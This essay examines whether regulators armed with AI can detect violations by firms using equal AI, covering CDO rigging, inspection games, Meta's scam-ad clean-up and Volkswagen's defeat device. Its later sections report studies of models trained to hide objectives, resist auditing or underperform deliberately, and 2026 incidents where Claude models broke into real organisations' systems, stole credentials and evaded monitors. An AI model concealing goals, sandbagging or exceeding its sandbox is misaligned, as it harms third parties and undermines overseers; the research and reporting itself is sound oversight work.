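The second of these questions is in dispute. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to tests like these because it exempts research, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The argument has some appeal, because a law on products need not cover every experiment in a company's laboratory. But an experiment that breaks into other companies' live systems is no longer confined to the laboratory, and the exemption would be harder to defend for a model that the company was already selling. If the lawyers are right, a team of 160 could no more fine a company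 under the Act over these tests than a team of 36 could.

### Whether AI agents can replace scarce staff

A call for 160 officials assumes that the work needs people. Supporters of giving regulators equally capable AI can reply that a small team with thousands of agents might do more than a large team without them, so agencies' trouble with hiring would matter less. Some regulators are already acting on this idea.

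Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a particularly strong reason to try AI. It regulates about 35,500 firms and is due to take over the anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, including lawyers and accountants, from roughly two dozen professional bodies. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the FCA cannot cover such an increase with staff alone and will need software to read filings, rank risks and direct investigators to the worst offenders.

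In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the authority was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. That monitoring produces a billion rows of data a day, more than any plausible number of new recruits could read. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that in October he suggested agents could also help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while human specialists kept making the difficult judgments.

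Keeping those judgments with people limits how much time the agents can save. Suppose a case takes an official ten hours, eight to read the documents and two to decide. If agents did all the reading, each official could handle five times as many cases, and the AI Office's 36 people could do the work of 180, which is more than the think tanks asked for. The hours are invented, but the example suggests that agents could make up for a great deal of missing staff. Once officials no longer spend time reading, though, better agents won't increase the number of cases they can handle unless officials spend less than two hours on each decision.

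Newer AI may also be easier to install. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, almost as many regulators were at least piloting generative AI (52 percent) as older forms of machine learning (53 percent), even though generative AI had been widely available for only about three years. The report attributes this to suppliers selling generative AI ready-made, so that a buyer needs few engineers. Agents might also help with the obstacles to adoption, for example by converting old records or drafting the documents for a security assessment, though an official would still have to approve the assessment.

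But an agency needs some skilled staff before AI agents can reduce how many it needs. In the survey, 48 percent of regulators said a lack of training held back their use of AI, 47 percent cited a lack of talent, and 45 percent cited their technology and infrastructure. The World Bank's contributors found that, in poorer countries, the authorities with more advanced uses of AI, including agents, had generally been experimenting with it for six to eight years. The regulators with the greatest shortage of specialists may therefore be among the last to get agents that could make up for it.

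## Whether finding violations is harder than committing them

The third premise is that a regulator that has equally capable AI working in time can find violations with it. A firm and its regulator might each run a copy of the same model, with the firm telling its copy to hide a bribe in the accounts and the regulator telling its copy to find it. The copies are equally capable, so the outcome depends on how hard each task is and what each side knows.

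Suppose a firm and its regulator use copies of the same AI, but only the firm's copy has been told where a bribe is hidden among 10 million transactions. If the regulator's copy takes a minute to check each transaction, it needs 19 years to check them all. A thousand copies would finish in a week, so a regulator with enough computing power could overcome the firm's advantage. But the bribe may be visible only when an investigator compares two particular transactions. Ten million transactions form about 50 trillion pairs, and at a minute per pair, a thousand copies would need 95,000 years to check them all.

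A good investigator would follow names, dates and amounts instead of comparing every record with every other. A firm using the same model as the regulator can anticipate this approach. It can also use another copy of the model to check whether its accounts look suspicious, and revise them until they don't. The regulator therefore needs something the firm cannot reproduce, such as records from the firm's bank or a random choice of what to examine.

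Moving second helps the regulator, because a firm cannot easily change its accounts after filing them, while the regulator can keep examining them for years with newer models.

### Rare violations and false positives

Most transactions are lawful, which makes even a very accurate detector unreliable. If 1,000 of 10 million transactions are violations, a detector that catches 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful transactions will flag 990 violations and 99,990 lawful transactions. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If an official needs an hour to check each flag, checking them all will keep about 63 people busy for a year.

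Catching more of the violations would hardly help, because a detector that caught all of them would find only ten more and produce just as many false positives. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would leave about 1,000 false positives, so roughly half the flags would be correct.

A second check could achieve this if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates, both checks would flag about 980 violations and 1,000 lawful transactions. But a second copy of the same model is a poor second check, because it would probably wrongly flag the same odd but lawful transactions as the first. The second check needs new information, such as the supplier's own copy of an invoice.

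Rare violations are less of a problem when they are concentrated in a few firms. Suppose the 10 million transactions belong to 1,000 firms of equal size, and one firm committed all 1,000 violations. The detector would flag about 100 transactions at each honest firm and 1,080 at the guilty one, so it would be obvious which firm to inspect. If every firm committed one violation instead, each would have about 101 flags, and the regulator couldn't use the totals to choose between them. A regulator choosing which firms to inspect can therefore tolerate many more false positives than one choosing which transactions to punish, at least when the worst offenders break the rules often.

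### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

The most precise argument that violators have the advantage comes from finance. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) showed that, under a plausible mathematical assumption, a bank could rig its financial products in full public view without any buyer being able to tell.

The products are collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which a bank makes by pooling loans and selling claims on the payments. The shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a pool of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million unless the borrower defaults. A buyer who purchases the right to the first $80 million loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default. If each has a 10 percent chance of default and the defaults are independent, the chance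 of that is under one in a thousand. Economists had argued that pooling also protects buyers who know less than the bank, because private knowledge about individual loans matters little once the bank has combined many of them.

That argument concerned a bank selling one product. A bank that sells thousands can use its private knowledge to choose which loans go into each product. In the model, the loans fall into classes, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, while loans in the other classes default half the time. Buyers know roughly how many lemon classes to expect, but only the bank knows which they are. An honest bank distributes the loans among its products at random, while a dishonest one puts more than the expected share of lemons into a few products.

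Relatively few lemons can ruin a product. Suppose a product with 400 loans pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 default. With no lemons, about 200 loans will default, give or take 10, and the product has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the bank replaces 60 ordinary loans with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 230 and the chance of failure to nearly a half. The number of lemons needed grows only with the square root of the number of loans. In a product with 40,000 loans and an equally cautious threshold, 600 lemons, or 1.5 percent of the pool, would have the same effect.

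To catch this, a buyer has to find a group of products that contain too many loans from the same group of classes. One can draw the portfolio as a network, with a dot for each product and each class, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. The rigged products and the lemon classes then form a patch with more lines than chance would produce. Computer scientists call finding such a patch the densest subgraph problem. The buyer can see every line but doesn't know which classes are lemons, which is the only thing the bank keeps secret.

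The obvious way to detect rigging is to check every group of products and count the classes they share. A portfolio of 1,000 products contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and a computer that checked a trillion groups a second would need more than 8,000 years to get through them all. A computer a hundred times faster could check groups of eleven in about the same time, but not groups of twelve. The bank needs only a few random choices to rig the portfolio, and it can add more products with almost no extra effort.

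Cleverer methods do catch crude rigging. Suppose the bank has 1,000 products, each containing 400 loans drawn from 10,000 classes. It takes its lemons from 200 of those classes and puts 60 into each of 100 products. Two rigged products will have about 30 classes in common, against 16 for two honest ones, so comparing products in pairs will reveal the rigging. Arora and colleagues surveyed the known methods and limited their rigging to what none of those methods would catch, which also limits how much the bank can gain.

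They then assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, can reliably distinguish a rigged portfolio from a random one. If that is true, giving the buyer the bank's own AI does not help. A more capable model may be better at inventing algorithms, but it cannot find a fast one that doesn't exist, and extra computing power stops being enough as the portfolio grows.

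In the paper's formulas, being unable to check multiplies the buyers' loss by about the square root of the number of loans in each class. With 100 loans per class, the loss is about ten times as large. The ratio is the same for ordinary CDOs, whose payments fall gradually as defaults rise instead of stopping at a threshold, but both losses are much smaller.

Honest sellers lose too, because they cannot prove that they are honest. Arora and colleagues worked through an example where the seller needs cash and values a dollar of loans at 90 cents. Selling nothing costs this seller 9 percent of the portfolio's face value, and selling the loans directly costs 6.23 percent. Selling CDOs to buyers who can check them reduces the cost to 2.34 percent. Buyers who cannot check them assume the worst and pay less, which raises the cost to 8.54 percent, nearly as much as selling nothing.

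It is uncertain how much of this applies to real products. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, described the result. In a comment, Keith Irwin objected that a problem that becomes hopeless as it grows can still be manageable at the sizes banks use. A buyer might also need only a rough answer. Barak replied that he and his co-authors had not studied actual products, but that he would expect them to be more complicated than the model and so harder to check. He added that buyers in practice ran simple simulations, which would miss such rigging. Irwin's objection still seems right as far as it goes, since the theorem gives no portfolio size at which checking becomes impractical.

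### Whether AI has weakened the assumption

Nobody has proved the assumption about dense subgraphs. It goes further than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. That conjecture concerns the hardest cases of a problem, whereas the bank needs even randomly built portfolios to be hard to check. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the shorter version of the paper, called the assumption plausible but possibly false. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009), a blog post about the result, warned that a clever algorithm could disprove it at any time.

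That warning became more serious in 2026, when AI began to overturn similar assumptions. In *Podcast about the Topic*, a collection of posts, the University of Texas complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported that an Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two standard problems, refuting conjectures that were roughly 50 years old. The improvements were tiny. The time needed to solve one of the problems, 3SUM, had seemed to grow as the square of the input size, but the new exponent is 1.9992.

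Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late October. The hypothesis was that solving a basic logic problem with n variables takes time exponential in n. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time. For a million variables, ignoring constants, this reduces the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 270,000. That is a great theoretical advance, but the problem is still infeasible to solve at that size.

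Neither result provides a fast way to find a hidden dense subgraph. If anything, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from October, is bad news for people who have to search, because it implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

The best evidence on the assumption itself comes from a closely related problem called planted clique. Somebody takes a random network, in which each pair of points has an even chance of being linked, and links all the points in one group to one another. The task is to detect the group. In a network of a million points, chance alone produces such groups of up to about 40 points, so in principle a search could recognise anything larger. But the known fast methods need a group whose size is proportional to the square root of the number of points, which here is 1,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting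 and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives a faster way to detect groups about a third of that size, and notes that decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time method for groups that grow more slowly than the square root.

Cryptographers still trust the planted clique conjecture enough to base encryption on it. In November Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, designed an encryption scheme that is secure if this conjecture and one other hold. They also pointed to an earlier proof that a broad family of algorithms cannot find a hidden dense patch in a two-sided network, which is the form the CDO problem takes. But that proof doesn't rule out other algorithms, and nobody has shown that the two-sided assumption follows from planted clique. Arora and colleagues also used larger hidden patches than the cryptographers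 did, and deliberately stated their assumption in nearly the strongest form consistent with what experts then knew.

No one is known to have broken the assumption, but this would be stronger evidence that it holds if AI companies had tried hard to break it and published the results. Aaronson noticed that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October included none on cryptography, and he heard that the companies were only beginning to test, discreetly, whether their models could break important systems. A bank or government that found a fast algorithm might also keep it secret.

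If somebody did publish a method for checking portfolios, buyers could use it, and banks might look for another arrangement that is hard to check. They could base one on any of many hard mathematical problems. For example, multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 is easy, but recovering the two factors from 39,888,977 is much harder, and factoring a 1,000-digit number can be infeasible. Arora and colleagues describe a contract whose payment depends on a factor of such a number. Only the contract's author could price it, so no sensible investor would buy it. An arrangement that hides a violation also has to look like ordinary business, which rules out most arrangements based on such problems.

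### The inspection game

The violator's third advantage would remain even if inspections were perfect. Inspections cost money, so a regulator that deterred every violation would have reason to stop inspecting. Game theorists call this problem the inspection game and have studied it since the 1960s, at first for arms control.

Let g be the firm's gain from a violation, F the fine if the regulator catches it, c the cost of an inspection, and b the value to the regulator of catching a violation. If every inspection of a guilty firm finds the violation, the payoffs are as follows.

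| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm: g − F; regulator: b − c | Firm: g; regulator: 0 |
| Firm complies | Firm: 0; regulator: −c | Firm: 0; regulator: 0 |

When F is larger than g and b is larger than c, neither side can settle on one choice. If the regulator always inspected, the firm would comply, and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the regulator therefore stopped, the firm would violate, and inspecting would be worthwhile again. The game has an equilibrium only when each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. Write p for the chance of an inspection and q for the chance of a violation. Then

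p × F = g, so p = g/F, and q × b = c, so q = c/b.

In one example, a firm gains €1 million from a violation and is fined €10 million if caught. An inspection costs the regulator €20,000, and catching a violation is worth €2 million to it. The regulator inspects 10 percent of the time and the firm violates 1 percent of the time. If AI cuts the cost of an inspection to €2,000, the violation rate falls to 0.1 percent and the inspection rate stays the same. If the fine doubles instead, the regulator inspects half as often, so the violation rate doesn't change.

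Cheaper inspections support the proposal to answer AI with AI, but the same technology can also make inspections less likely to succeed. If an inspection of a guilty firm finds the violation with probability s, the equilibrium inspection rate becomes p = g/(sF) and the violation rate becomes q = c/(sb). With s at 50 percent, the regulator has to inspect 20 percent of the time, and the firm violates 2 percent of the time. If the firm's AI reduces s to 5 percent, the formula gives an inspection rate of 200 percent, which is impossible. Even if the regulator inspects every time, the expected fine is then only €500,000, so the firm always violates. In this example, the regulator loses control once s falls below 10 percent, and making inspections cheaper cannot restore it.

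A regulator can do better than the equilibrium if it can commit itself in advance. Suppose inspections are perfect again, and the regulator announces that it will inspect a random 11 percent of firms whatever happens. A violation now costs a firm €1.1 million on average and gains it €1 million, so the firm complies. At €20,000 an inspection, this costs the regulator an average of €2,200 per firm. The promise is hard to keep, because officials would have to keep paying for inspections that find nothing, and a legislature might cut their budget for that reason. The selection also has to be random. If the regulator's AI picked the firms without a random draw, a firm with the same model could guess which ones it would pick.

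### Why concealment can fail

One advantage an investigator has over the buyer of a CDO is that the buyer has to decide before the loans succeed or fail, while the investigator usually arrives afterwards. In the simple version of the model, the defaults reveal which classes are lemons. If each class contains 40 loans, the chance that every loan in an ordinary class defaults is about one in a trillion, so a class in which every loan has defaulted is almost certainly a lemon. Anyone with a list of the lemons can then count how many each product contains.

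Hindsight helps less when lemon classes are not much worse than ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues considered a case where default rates ranged from 20 to 80 percent in ordinary classes and from 50 to 80 percent in lemon classes. Half the ordinary classes would then look like lemons even after the event. The researchers proved that finding the rigged products can remain hard in a related model, but could not prove it for their main one. CITP therefore went too far in saying that a buyer who had lost money could not prove tampering.

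An investigator may also be able to demand the bank's own assessment of its loans, which could reveal the lemons without better algorithms. The buyer's problem is hard only because the bank has secret information, and compulsory process, the legal power to force someone to hand over evidence, is a way to obtain it. This works less well if the firm can shape what inspectors see.

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* mentions the Abacus case. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against a CDO help select particularly bad mortgages for it. Two banks that bought parts of the CDO lost almost $1 billion within months. The allegation concerned who had chosen the mortgages and what the buyers had known about that choice. Investigators would look for the answer in messages and testimony,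 because they could not have found it in the product's structure alone.

Checking a suspicion is often much easier than forming one. If an informant says that invoice 4,417 is false, an investigator can call the supplier instead of searching 10 million records. But checking can still be hard for people. A computer program confirmed OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, yet Dana Moshkovitz, an expert who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks trying to understand it. No program can confirm a finding of fraud that way. If an AI's reasoning about complicated accounts is as hard to follow as that proof, the officials who have to rely on it may find checking as slow as searching.

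A firm that breaks a rule repeatedly has to hide every violation. If each of 300 false invoices has an independent 1 percent chance of discovery, an investigator has a 95 percent chance of discovering at least one. But the chances may not be independent, since the firm's AI could hide all 300 invoices in the same way. The chance of discovering any of them might then be little more than 1 percent, though an investigator who worked out the method would probably find them all.

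A violator must also keep the violation hidden over time. A violation with a 5 percent chance of discovery each year has a 40 percent chance of being discovered within ten years. If better tools raise the annual chance by five percentage points every year, so that it reaches 50 percent in the tenth, the ten-year chance is 97 percent. The adoption lag is therefore less damaging than it first appears, because an agency that is eighteen months behind can examine accounts from eighteen months ago with a model as good as the one that prepared them.

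A regulator cannot wait indefinitely. The law may set a deadline for bringing a case, firms may lawfully delete old records, and a manager who expects to leave in three years may not care what an investigator finds five years after that.

Regulators also learn of violations from insiders. If 50 employees know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. AI weakens this protection, because a firm that gives the work to obedient AI may need only three people to know, which reduces the chance to 3 percent. This loss could matter more than any change in the quality of auditing software. A regulator with the same AI cannot make up for it by running more copies, because the missing witnesses would have told the regulator things the accounts do not contain.

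### What cybersecurity suggests

In computer security, attackers and defenders can use the same tools to look for the same software flaws, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to repair. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models both this contest and ground invasions. In both models, growing investment by the two sides helps the attacker when both are investing little and the defender when both are investing a great deal.

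In a simplified version of the software model, a program has ten flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability r, independently of the other side. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − r(1 − r))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
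| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, more searching mostly turns up flaws that only one side knows about, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, the defender has repaired nearly all of them. The attacker's chance of success ranges from 9 to 94 percent across the table, even though the two sides are equally skilled in every row. If this is a fair guide, equally capable AI could favour violators for years before it favoured regulators, or the reverse, depending on the starting point.

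In this model, the regulator can be either the defender or the attacker. A firm looking for a gap in the regulator's controls is the attacker and needs only one gap. A firm hiding something it has already done has to find and remove every trace, while the regulator needs only one that the firm missed. The regulator is then in the attacker's position, and very capable AI on both sides would help the firm. If there are ten traces and the firm has a 99 percent chance of finding each, the regulator has less than a 10 percent chance of catching the firm.

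That changes if even one of the ten traces is something the firm cannot remove, such as a record at somebody else's bank. The regulator then has at least a 99 percent chance of finding that trace. So as AI improves, it matters more whether evidence exists outside the firm's control.

Evidence from 2026 shows that both attackers and defenders can gain a lot. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed what attackers can gain. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

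Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The model found it in 60 hours. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on usage in its search for cryptographic weaknesses. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so no users had to replace it.

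HAWK is an encouraging example for regulators, but the conditions were unusually good. The designers had published the whole method and invited people to attack it. Other experts could check the attack, so they would soon have caught a false positive. The designers also wanted to know about the weakness and acted on it immediately. A regulator investigating a company may have none of these advantages. The nearest equivalent in regulation is requiring a firm to submit a product for approval before selling it, because the regulator can then look for problems before anyone suffers a loss. It can also refuse approval if the firm withholds information.

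### Rules that favour each side

Rules are easiest to enforce when a violation leaves evidence with somebody who has no reason to hide it. When an employer reports wages to the tax authority, the employee can't easily understate them. A customer can have a food product tested, and a neighbour can measure the noise from a factory. For rules like these, AI mainly helps the regulator compare records it can already get, and the firm's AI can do little to prevent that.

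Violations are much harder to find when a rule depends on what somebody knew or intended. Insider trading law forbids trading on certain confidential information. The trade is on record, but it would be legal if the trader had only read the newspapers. The regulator's AI might find a thousand well-timed trades and still need a message or a witness to show which traders had the information. Standards such as "reasonable care" cause a different problem, because both sides can know what happened and still disagree about whether it was a violation.

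A rule is also hard to enforce when each act is lawful by itself and only the combination breaks it, as with the rigged CDOs. A different rule can make violations easier to find. To enforce a ban on favouring some products with better loans, a regulator must search for a pattern, but if the bank is required to distribute loans using random numbers from a public authority, the regulator only has to check that it did so. Arora and colleagues mention public random numbers as a possible remedy, although they note that a bank may have legitimate reasons for choosing which loans go together. *Complex Financial Products* raises the question of whether regulators should ban products that nobody can verify.

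Several of these difficulties apply at once to rules about how AI developers use their internal models. If a developer uses an unreleased model internally in a forbidden way, customers, banks and neighbours may have no record of it. Very few employees may know, and the harm might be irreversible before regulators have a better way to detect the violation. Almost all the evidence would be on computers that the developer controls.

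## When the regulated firm controls the evidence

An AI that looks for violations can work only with the records it has. A better model may notice subtler signs of a violation in them, but if a firm's records would look the same whether or not it had broken a rule, no analysis of them can tell the two cases apart.

Suppose 5 percent of the firms in an industry pay bribes, and a regulator's AI never wrongly flags an honest firm's accounts. If nine in ten guilty firms prepare accounts good enough to fool the AI, a clean result lowers the chance that a firm pays bribes only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. If the same AI instead reads the records of the firm's bank, and only one in ten guilty firms looks clean there, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.5 percent.

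### Meta's Ad Library

In 2024 Japanese officials were worried about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. They checked on Meta, which owns both platforms, by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints a December 2025 Reuters report on Meta's response, based on internal documents.

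Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for when looking for scams in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They wrote that they wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 of these ads in a week, and then none for four days.

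A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. It is unclear whether the clean-up was the reason, since the responsible ministry declined to comment. Meta thought the tactic had worked well enough to use in other countries, and built a long list of keywords that regulators in each one might search for.

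Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta was removing them from its platforms too. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Deleting a scam ad does stop it from cheating anyone. But the officials were using their searches as a sample to judge how common scams were, and Meta had removed scam ads more thoroughly from that sample than from the rest of its ads. If 10,000 scam ads were running and the officials' usual searches found 500 of them, deleting those 500 would make scams appear to fall by 100 percent when they had fallen by 5 percent.

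Better AI would have helped the officials somewhat, even if they could use only the library. It could have tried thousands of new search terms, chosen at random so that Meta could not prepare for them, and recognised a fake celebrity from the picture alone. It would probably have found many of the other 9,500 ads.

But Meta ran the library and could learn what people searched for. It also changed its systems to recheck every ad that appeared in a new search, so the more a regulator searched, the more ads Meta would have deleted. That would be good for users, but the regulator still wouldn't know how many scams had reached people before the search. Meta made this harder to find out by showing only active ads by default, which left out ads it had already blocked.

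Officials also could not learn from the library whether verification would work, but Meta had found in its own tests that mandatory verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29 percent in the places that required it. Meta could have introduced it in any country within six weeks, but estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. An AI searching the library could not have found any of these figures.

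Other governments had evidence that Meta could not edit. In February 2024, police in Singapore reported that more than 90 percent of social media fraud victims there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. Taiwan built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens could report scams, and made Meta verify all advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry said investment scam ads fell by 96 percent.

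It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to Taiwan's AI. Meta's staff had calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, which would have been a good reason to comply even if the ministry had no AI. Some of the ads had also moved to other countries. When ads were blocked in Taiwan, Meta's systems showed them more often to users elsewhere, where a regulator scanning only Taiwanese ads would not have seen them.

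### Volkswagen's emissions

Meta changed what officials saw when they searched, and Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently when officials tested them. US regulators approved new cars based on a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

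A small team at West Virginia University uncovered the difference while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The team fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

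The researchers did not need to be as sophisticated as Volkswagen's engineers, or even to know that the software existed. An AI analysing the laboratory results would have found nothing wrong, however capable it was, because the results accurately showed that the cars were clean in the laboratory.

The road tests showed the excess emissions but not their cause. After the team published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

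AI might have shortened those sixteen months if the regulators had obtained the software. In 2017 Moritz Contag and fellow computer scientists found the deception in the code of Volkswagen's engine controllers, then wrote a program to look for similar tricks in more than 900 versions of such code. AI is very well suited to this kind of work.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An AI model can also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so an auditor who can only question it may miss problems. In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment that gave auditors different kinds of access to a language model with a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained the model to give whatever answers it believed the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even if users would not want them. They had it read documents describing 52 supposed biases of these systems, such as rating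 recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They rewarded it for exploiting most of the biases and trained it to conceal its objective.

Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Only one team worked under that restriction, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck.

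Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to examine its internal workings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success. These rates may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic had also used this task to develop it.

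*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave more complicated results. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including scepticism toward AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its behaviour each time. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

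With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. Other ways of questioning a model, such as dictating the first words of its answer or having it continue a piece of raw text, made no difference by themselves. When a second AI used the raw-text method to try many varied prompts, the success rate rose to 58 percent. Interpretability tools helped with some models, but on average they lowered the success rate with those the researchers had trained most thoroughly to resist questioning. The investigator failed to uncover the secret in nearly four out of five attempts on the hardest group of models.

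So more access is not enough if the investigator cannot use it well. The investigator never used the raw-text method in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But AuditBench did not test access to training data, which mattered so much in the earlier experiment. Its best methods also depend on permissions that a company doesn't have to give outsiders.

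Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues that is closer to the Volkswagen case. Some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors who could only question the models from outside could not identify which ones.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. The review started on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

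Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, caught part of one attack when it automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and 15 real systems had already run the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude stole login details from it and used them to get further into the company's systems.

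Anthropic's search had missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It screened them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no further incidents of similar severity.

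Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had told the models they were in a simulation and they had apparently believed it. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. By then it had examined the models' internal workings and rerun the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Outsiders with only the July account could not have done this work.

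Anthropic tested its own new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. Any firm that writes its own account of what it did could mislead a regulator's AI in the same way.

The authorities apparently learned of all four incidents from Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, did not need the company to tell it what Claude had done in the incident it reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident as coming from the institute's own testing.

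According to Kwon and Casper, companies must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither state's law provides for independent verification. The deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the seven months that passed before Anthropic found the January incident. They may even discourage companies from searching, since finding an incident creates a duty to report it. Anthropic searched voluntarily. Its agreement with METR gives the investigators wide access to transcripts and staff, but it lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.

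### What the state can compel

A state can use legal powers to compel evidence instead of relying on public databases and voluntary disclosures, but each power covers different evidence and leaves the firm different ways to resist.

An agency can use a subpoena, or in the EU a formal request for information, to demand any document, data or testimony it can describe. In Meta's case, that could have included the verification tests and the keyword lists. A firm can dispute what is relevant, propose narrower search terms or claim that documents are confidential legal advice. If it refuses outright, a US agency generally has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which can take months.

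A firm can also hand over far more documents than officials can read, and AI would help a great deal with this. At two minutes each, two million documents would take one official about 39 years. An AI could read them in days and find, for example, that several emails refer to a report the firm has not handed over. As Anthropic's search of its own transcripts suggests, a regulator that could demand such transcripts from a developer could use its own AI to search for incidents the developer had missed or preferred not to find. But it could not search transcripts the developer had not kept, and it would have to trust the developer to hand over all the rest.

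Inspections can uncover facts that nobody wrote down. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, watch how staff use a system or test a model with questions the firm has not seen. Inspections are weakest when the firm knows when the inspector is coming and what the test will be, as Volkswagen did. A firm can also decide which rooms and employees the inspector sees first.

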